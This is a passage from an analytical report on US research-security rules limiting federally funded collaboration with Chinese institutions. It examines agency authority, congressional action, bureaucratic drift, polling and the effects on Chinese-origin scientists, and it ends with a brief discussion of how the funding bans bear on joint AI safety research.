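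OMB also invited comments on its grants rule, but the rule would change who makes grant policy in future, as Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) explains. Agencies are currently supposed to put OMB's guidance into their own regulations before applying it to universities. Under the new rule, each later amendment by OMB would bind agencies and grant-holders as soon as OMB chose, without further rulemaking by the agencies. OMB calls this separate agency rulemaking "redundant" and a drain on resources.

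Some agencies already apply changes to OMB's guidance without amending their own regulations. NSF has not amended its regulations on the guidance since 2014, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but it has applied later changes to its grants. One of those changes lets an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities.

### How far courts defer

Judges defer to officials most on assessments of foreign threats and least on whether Congress gave an agency the power it is using. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

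The Entity List is the hardest of these measures to challenge, because Congress removed ordinary judicial review. A listed party can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. The textile maker Changji Esquel, listed by the Commerce Department over forced labour in Xinjiang, made the second argument, saying that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because the company could not show that the department had violated a clear statutory prohibition.

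The 1260H list is subject to ordinary judicial review, and a judge suspended WuXi AppTec's listing after the company challenged it. Congress has not clearly ruled out such review for the Section 1286 list. According to AAU, the defence act for 2024 required the Defense Department to notify people it suspects of knowingly dealing with listed institutions, and created an appeals procedure. This helps American researchers answer accusations but does not allow a listed institution such as Fudan to contest its entry.

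An American scientist whose proposal is rejected is unlikely to win in court, because agencies have wide discretion to choose among projects. A university could more easily challenge the policy itself, but it might need a second lawsuit to recover money from a cancelled award. In an August 2025 emergency ruling on NIH grants, the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to the agency's guidance to continue in federal district court but indicated that claims over the cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

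Defendants under the China Initiative had full trials, and several won, but it was much harder for them to challenge the decision to prosecute. Under the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Armstrong*, a defendant who alleges racial bias must show that prosecutors spared people of other races in a similar position, and no dataset allows that comparison for scientists.

OMB's rule may face the most serious dispute over legal authority. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that tells one of its deputy directors to provide "overall direction and leadership to the executive branch on financial management matters". Congress passed that law to reduce fraud and waste.

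The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might read the law as allowing OMB to give orders about managing federal money. But the law refers to the executive branch and does not expressly let OMB bind universities. No federal court appears to have decided the point. Judges might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The 41 agencies that joined the proposal have their own powers over grants, so a ruling against OMB would not necessarily stop them from adopting the China section on their own.

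### What Congress left out of the defence act

In July 2025, the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence act for 2026 by 55–2, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 26–1. The full House passed its bill, which came to include the SAFE Research Act, by 231–196 in September. The Senate passed its version by 77–20 in October.

The leaders of the armed services committees negotiated a single text from the House and Senate bills and released it on 8 December. No formal conference committee met, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The House passed the text 312–112 two days later, and the Senate passed it on 17 December, again by 77–20.

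*What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the NDAA text left out the SAFE Research Act and two other restrictions on universities. One, a Senate clause, would have barred universities with Defense Department research from signing contracts with covered countries or foreign entities of concern, starting in 2027. The other, a House clause, would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years.

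The American Physical Society and AAU opposed the SAFE Research Act because they expected it to do far-reaching damage to American research. Their campaign may have helped to defeat it, but the votes are not evidence of this. House support for the annual defence bill rose by 81 votes between September and December, after negotiators had dropped the act and made many other changes. McKenzie reports that President Trump had threatened a veto over clauses on the names of military bases and on collective bargaining, which the negotiators also removed.

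Moolenaar, the SAFE Research Act's sponsor, welcomed other measures against China in the final text of the defence act, including limits on federal dealings with Chinese biotechnology companies. He also got some of what he wanted from the Defense Department without a new law. Three weeks after Trump signed the act, the department issued its January memorandum. The department said the memorandum reflected "close alignment with congressional oversight efforts", and named Moolenaar's select committee and four committees that write defence law or budgets.

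The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a response to the committee's investigation. Moolenaar gave his reason there: "We cannot allow research funding to contribute to the rise of China's military." His committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the House floor. The pending SIRA bills would for the first time give a ban based on many lists its own statute.

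### The freeze on the grants rule

OMB planned to make its grants rule final by 1 October 2026. Congress prevented that with section 157 of September's temporary spending act, which the Senate had added to a House bill, H.R. 6500. The freeze covers the whole rule, not just the section on China.

Most of the public argument had been about parts of the rule other than the ban on work with China. The University of Michigan, which asked OMB in July to withdraw the draft, lists the main concerns as political appointees' reviews of grants, wider powers to cancel awards, and an end to fixed-amount awards. A member of Congress could therefore have supported the freeze because of any of these provisions without objecting to the ban.

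## Democratic choice or bureaucratic drift

An agency can stay within its legal powers and still adopt a policy that Congress would have voted down. Political scientists call it bureaucratic drift when officials, in carrying out a policy, move it away from what the legislature that authorised it wanted. *A Race for the Regs*, an article on federal rulemaking, takes the label from Kenneth Shepsle and the underlying idea from 1987 and 1989 articles by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.

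There are three rival accounts of how the research-security rules came about: they carry out what Democrats and Republicans both want, officials stretched narrow mandates, or a few legislators steered agencies without getting a law passed. Each account explains some of the measures better than others.

### How drift works

In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (writing as McNollgast, 1999) described two dangers lawmakers face when they leave decisions to an agency. In agency drift, officials follow their own agenda. In political drift, an elected official with influence over the agency, such as a president or the head of an oversight committee, gets it to depart from what the majority agreed.

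Suppose Congress bans funding for work with universities on one list, and an agency extends the ban to a dozen other universities. The Senate wants to undo the extension, but the House prefers the wider ban and blocks the bill. The wider ban survives, although it could not have passed both chambers. Congress's failure to overturn a policy is therefore poor evidence that Congress wanted it.

Lawmakers can guard against bureaucratic drift by making agencies publish drafts, give reasons and answer to judges. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in a 1987 article that such procedures let constituents and courts help monitor agencies, according to Wikisum's student notes on the article. Congress has exempted the Entity List and most grant conditions from public comment, which makes drift easier but does not prove that it happened.

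To prove drift, a critic has to show that an agency departed from what Congress agreed, and offer some evidence that the majority behind the law would have objected. A deliberately broad grant of power counts against drift, as does a later law adopting the agency's policy. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz 2015) also compares agency rules with what voters want. That is a separate test, because a policy can depart from a statute and still be popular.

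### Is there a settled bipartisan will?

Both parties want to prevent the Chinese military from exploiting American research. Congress has put research-security clauses into successive defence acts under leaders of both parties, and President Biden kept the memorandum that President Trump had issued. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in July 2026, its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, said that American research "cannot be weaponized by the People's Liberation Army", as quoted in GovCIO's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

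Voters are more divided, at least about people and exchanges. Most polling has been about Chinese students, as in Pew Research Center (2025), the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Still Not Sold on Trump’s Plan for 600,000 Chinese Students* (2025). Two polls came closer to research. *Republicans and Democrats Split on China Policy* (Kafura and Smeltz, 2021) reported a Chicago Council question on scientific exchange, and *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington’s tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reported a question on a ban covering researchers.

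| Poll | Date and sample | Subject, in the pollster's words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2–8 September 2025, 4,351 adults | "whether or not to limit Chinese students studying in the U.S." | 50% support limits, 47% oppose |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | March or May 2026, about 1,000 adults | "limiting the number of Chinese students studying in the United States" | 53% oppose; 69% of Republicans favour, 74% of Democrats oppose |
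| Rasmussen Reports | 13 and 16–17 November 2025, 1,155 likely voters | "allowing 600,000 students from China to attend American universities" | 43% support admitting them, 44% oppose |
| Collitt and colleagues | June 2025, over 2,000 adults | "a broad ban on students and researchers from China" | 23% support |
| Kafura and Smeltz | 7–26 July 2021 | "restricting the exchange of scientific research between the United States and China" | 73% of Republicans favour, 59% of Democrats oppose |

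The Pew wording comes from Pew's questionnaire, and the Rasmussen wording from Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), which covers an August poll on the same proposal. The other phrases come from the pollsters' summaries, so the full questions may have been worded differently.

The questions about students are weak evidence on research rules. A voter may want fewer Chinese undergraduates and have no opinion on whether an NSF grant should pay for a paper coauthored with Fudan researchers. Some of the support for limits is not specific to China, since 34% of Americans would also limit students from Canada, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans tend to view international students positively, though some support limitations* (2025). Support for limiting Chinese students was 55% in February 2021 and has since fallen, mainly because Democrats changed their minds.

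The question on scientific exchange is more relevant, but it is five years old and the parties gave opposite answers. In another Chicago Council on Global Affairs comparison, half of the public favoured restricting scientific exchange with China, compared with 27% of international-relations scholars. Public opinion may have softened since. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, found that more than half of the public now supports cooperation and engagement with China.

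Export controls have much firmer support. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs report, 69% of Americans would prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 87% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. An official defending the Entity List can fairly cite that figure, but it is weak evidence of what Americans think about banning joint papers.

People who know the subject mostly prefer conditions on collaboration to bans. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 1,249 foreign-policy specialists and 7,154 scientists in the United States a hypothetical NSF proposal that had passed peer review. The proposed work was unclassified and free of export controls, and the foreign partner was randomly assigned as either German or Chinese.

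| Response to the proposal | Specialists, German partner | Specialists, Chinese partner | Scientists, German partner | Scientists, Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it | 68.2% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Fund it with conditions | 29.6% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Do not fund it | 2.3% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

Wariness of China therefore extends well beyond Congress, and scientists share it. But few respondents in either group would refuse the project outright. Scientists who set conditions most often wanted a partner with no military ties, which is roughly what the government's lists are supposed to ensure. A supporter of the bans could argue that the lists apply that condition in advance. That argument works for an army academy but is weaker for Fudan, which the Defense Department listed without giving a reason, and for a company listed over forced labour.

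Defenders of the rules can also object that opinion polls should not determine grant conditions, since voters elect representatives to study such questions for them. This is a good objection to relying on polls, but Congress's own record is mixed. It passed a funding limit tied to one list but not the SAFE Research Act. There is good evidence of settled support for the measures Congress passed, but much less for a ban that covers a dozen lists.

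### Did officials stretch their mandates?

Defense Department policy departs furthest from statute. The law limited funding based on one list and allowed a waiver, but officials applied the limit to thirteen lists with no waiver. They also shifted the Section 1286 list from defence academies to prominent civilian universities. NSF and the White House budget office relied on general powers for their own proposals.

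The best defence of these officials is that Congress deliberately gave them broad powers. Legislators cannot vote on every Chinese laboratory, and one of the statutory criteria for the Section 1286 list requires only a serious risk of improper transfer. The officials also answer to an elected president, and when Congress disliked the grants rule, it froze the rule.

That defence is partly right, but the freeze also shows how hard it is to stop an agency. Opponents needed a temporary clause in a spending act that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Congress has not blocked the Defense Department's ban in this way, but by McNollgast's reasoning, that does not mean a majority wanted it.

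The department's ban differs somewhat from what Congress had just refused, which weakens the case for drift. The clauses that negotiators removed in December 2025 would have restricted universities' contracts and lead researchers' other work, whereas the ban applies to research the department pays for. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the department's research-security programme into law. If Congress passes it, the department can claim approval after the fact.

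Agency drift explains NSF's ban especially poorly, because the agency's staff had been working on a milder measure, the TRUST reviews. NSF gave up its earlier attempt to balance risks and benefits when it announced the ban, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which summarises a report in *Science*.

In *Protecting American Innovation*, her written testimony as NSF's research-security chief, Keiser (2026) said that TRUST, the agency's case-by-case review, would continue alongside the ban. NSF had extended TRUST from quantum research to many technology programmes and expected to add others from late fiscal 2027. Since NSF was expanding this review, it had no obvious reason of its own to prohibit projects before reviewing them.

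### The March 2026 letter to NSF

Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, had asked NSF for a ban four months before it announced one. He wrote to Brian Stone, NSF's interim director, on 10 March 2026 and signed the letter alone. The letter mainly concerned NSF's SECURE programme, which Congress had ordered in the CHIPS and Science Act (Select Committee on China, 2026). Moolenaar wanted NSF to pause the programme's funding and investigate the two universities that led it, Washington and Texas A&M, because some of their researchers had published with Chinese defence institutions.

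Several of his examples involved the Chinese army itself, but the titles in his footnotes often suggest harmless subjects. One paper, written with the army's National University of Defense Technology, modelled how trucks choose their routes. He described it as research on the use of GPS data. Another, with authors from an army unit, was about a procedure for blocked heart arteries. He said it raised an "alarming possibility" of support for military operational research. A ceramics paper written with a laboratory that also studies missile materials was about dental uses.

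Moolenaar objected to the partners, but he was using these papers to argue that the universities had endangered taxpayer-funded research, and for that argument it matters that the paper was about trucks. It would not matter to someone who thinks American universities should never work with the Chinese army.

He ended the letter with four questions, the last of which was whether NSF would forbid using its awards for research with any organisation on a public US government entity list and, if not, why not. The letter contained no explicit threat to NSF's budget.

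On 2 April Khanna and Grace Meng, who chairs the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, wrote to NSF in response to the criticism of SECURE (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). They pointed out that former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice chaired one of the programme's advisory boards, and warned against policies that "create chilling effects" on Asian American communities. They did not mention the ban Moolenaar had requested.

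SECURE survived, and in July Keiser testified that its weekly briefings had reached thousands of people and that it would release a new screening tool that month. A week earlier, NSF had announced a ban much like the one in Moolenaar's last question. NSF kept the programme that a statute required but changed the grant terms it controlled. The theory of political drift would predict this, though Khanna and Meng's letter may also have helped SECURE.

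The sequence does not prove that the letter caused the ban. The Defense Department had issued a wider ban on 9 March, the day before Moolenaar wrote, and Keiser called NSF's policy "closely aligned" with it. NSF might have copied the department even without the letter. Drafts of the policy from before 10 March, if NSF has any, would help settle whether the letter caused the ban.

The committee's influence is easier to see with NSF-funded supercomputers. After Moolenaar wrote to NSF about foreign access to the machines, the agency required users to certify that their collaborators had no ties to restricted organisations and began reviews every six months, according to the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect US Supercomputing*. Keiser confirmed that NSF had worked closely with the committee on those safeguards.

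In *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026), the Select Committee on China welcomed the Defense Department's ban as a "long-sought reform". Moolenaar also wants a law. After NSF's announcement, the committee said that his SIRA bill would "codify" what the administration had done. Two agencies had given him much of what the bill contains before either chamber voted on it.

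Moolenaar's supporters can reply that this is how oversight should work. The committee investigates in public, its letters and reports are open to criticism, and an agency that spends public money ought to answer elected members. All of that is true. But Moolenaar represents one district, and as chairman he can use letters and hearings to influence policy without first persuading a majority. Scientists who objected had no vote in which they could try to defeat the policy.

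A more serious difficulty for this account is that the Trump administration may have wanted the bans all along. The president won a national election, and his appointees run the Defense Department. If they had already decided on the bans, Moolenaar's letters mattered less than he suggests. Even so, McNollgast counts presidents among the possible causes of political drift. When an agency goes beyond what Congress agreed to in a statute, the effect on that agreement is the same whether a president or a committee chairman got the agency to do it.

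### What universities gave up without being told to

Agencies under pressure put pressure on universities, and some universities then restrict more than any rule requires. Times Higher Education reported that the Defense Department ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties within two weeks. When the Select Committee on the CCP announced how many collaborations those universities had ended, it did not say how many the law already barred from federal funding and how many the universities could lawfully have continued.

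Universities' attitudes began to change much earlier. Xie and colleagues cite a campus survey in which 77% of 139 respondents said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018. Only 9% of 168 said it still did. The samples are small, and a university can stop encouraging such work without forbidding it.

Some evidence also counts against the charge of over-compliance. In July 2026 the Select Committee on the CCP complained that most research universities had not voluntarily banned federally funded work with listed organisations. Some apparent over-compliance is ordinary preparation. North Dakota State University, for example, asked its researchers to review their current and planned partnerships before NSF's ban begins (NDSU, 2026). Over-compliance occurs mainly in informal advice and individual refusals, and few universities seem to have made it formal policy.

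Informal refusals raise a legitimacy problem that written bans do not. A scientist can challenge a rule in court, comment on a draft or vote against the politician who wrote it. If her university's export-control office tells her to drop a lawful project, she can do none of these things, and the government agency can truthfully say it never required the refusal. The NeurIPS organisers corrected their mistake within days partly because it was in a public handbook, but people outside a university do not hear about phone calls from its lawyers.

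Universities may choose their partners, and one that refuses on moral grounds to work with a surveillance laboratory is exercising that freedom. The choice is less free when the university is responding to a threat to all its federal funding. Agencies could reduce the problem by answering written questions about particular projects within a fixed time. A university that then declined a project its funder had confirmed was allowed would be making its own decision.

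### Majority support and a minority's burden

Even if most voters supported every rule, the rules would heavily burden a small group. Scientists of Chinese origin have more colleagues in China than other American scientists do, and many cannot vote because they are not citizens. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might need to look harder at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may fail to protect them. The research-security rules do not mention ancestry, so this argument would rarely win a case, but the concern behind it still applies.

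A majority may decide how much risk the country should take and which research to fund. No scientist has a right to a federal grant for work with Beihang University. But majority support is a much worse justification for treating people as suspects because of where their families came from, and in public opinion, support for research restrictions is hard to separate from that suspicion. Collitt and colleagues found that 27% of Americans think people of Chinese descent in the country are more loyal to China than to the United States.

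They also ran an experiment in which respondents read an invented news article that blamed either "China" or the "Chinese government" for intellectual property theft. Of those who read about the government, 28% viewed Chinese immigrants very favourably, compared with 14% of those who read about China. In the first group, 21% thought people of Chinese descent were much more loyal to the United States, compared with 11% in the second.

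The Committee of 100's *State of Chinese Americans 2025 Survey Methodology* (2025) reports that the Committee funded the survey but NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted it. Because respondents were randomly assigned a version, the funder's views are unlikely to explain the difference. If one word can change opinions of immigrants this much, some support for restrictions may come from distrust of people the rules were never meant to target.

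Almost any policy on China will affect Chinese Americans more than others, so that alone should not give them a veto. They can reasonably demand proof that officials apply the rules evenly, and a way to contest mistakes. A majority in Congress addressed the first demand when it banned discrimination in the CHIPS and Science Act. But the agencies that GAO examined had not tested whether their safeguards worked, so they had not yet shown that they met this requirement.

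Civil-rights and scientific groups have won changes mostly by stopping policies and proposals they opposed. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative, negotiators in Congress dropped the SAFE Research Act and an attempt to revive the initiative through a spending bill, and Congress froze the White House grants rule. NSF also revised its draft guide after scientists and universities commented on it.

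Campaigners were only partly responsible for these successes. The Justice Department had lost embarrassing cases, and negotiators had many other reasons to trim a defence bill. But in most of these cases, decision-makers needed votes or had invited comments. The Defense Department needed neither for its matrix, and the same groups have had little visible effect on it. An agency's procedure may matter as much to a minority as the size of the opposing majority.

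### Whether anyone asked about AI safety

Recent polls on AI mainly cover rules at home or the race with China. A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even at some risk to the American lead. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

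In a Politico poll reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split over slowing down if the country might fall behind. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, and which country was ahead.

None of these well-known findings measures support for joint safety research with Chinese scientists, though another pollster may have asked about it directly. That support can't be inferred from them either. A voter who wants strict rules for American companies might welcome such research because it reduces a shared danger, or oppose it because it could help a rival.

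The executive branch has treated AI risk as a separate subject in diplomacy by agreeing to an official dialogue with Beijing. Neither its research rules nor the pending bills make that distinction. When politicians mention AI in this debate, they usually treat it as something to protect. Khanna included "sensitive AI" among the research that must not serve China's army. In his letter from the Select Committee on China, Moolenaar lists "AI explainability", the study of why a model gives the answers it does, among fields with military uses. He raises the same concern about a paper on making self-driving vehicles safer.

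Explainability can have military uses, because armies also want to know when they can trust their machines. But the letter contains no comparison of that risk with the benefit of understanding AI systems that both countries use. If no legislature or agency has made that comparison, the funding bans cover joint safety research by default, through lists that officials compiled for other reasons.

This silence gives neither side a mandate. Public worry about AI does not show that people want an exemption, and there is no record that Congress considered safety research and rejected it. An agency could therefore allow a narrow class of published safety projects without overruling a recorded decision, though it would have to stay within the statutes and should invite comments first. A useful poll would ask separately about research that both countries publish in full and dangerous tests that they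 keep private, because a sensible voter could support one and oppose the other.
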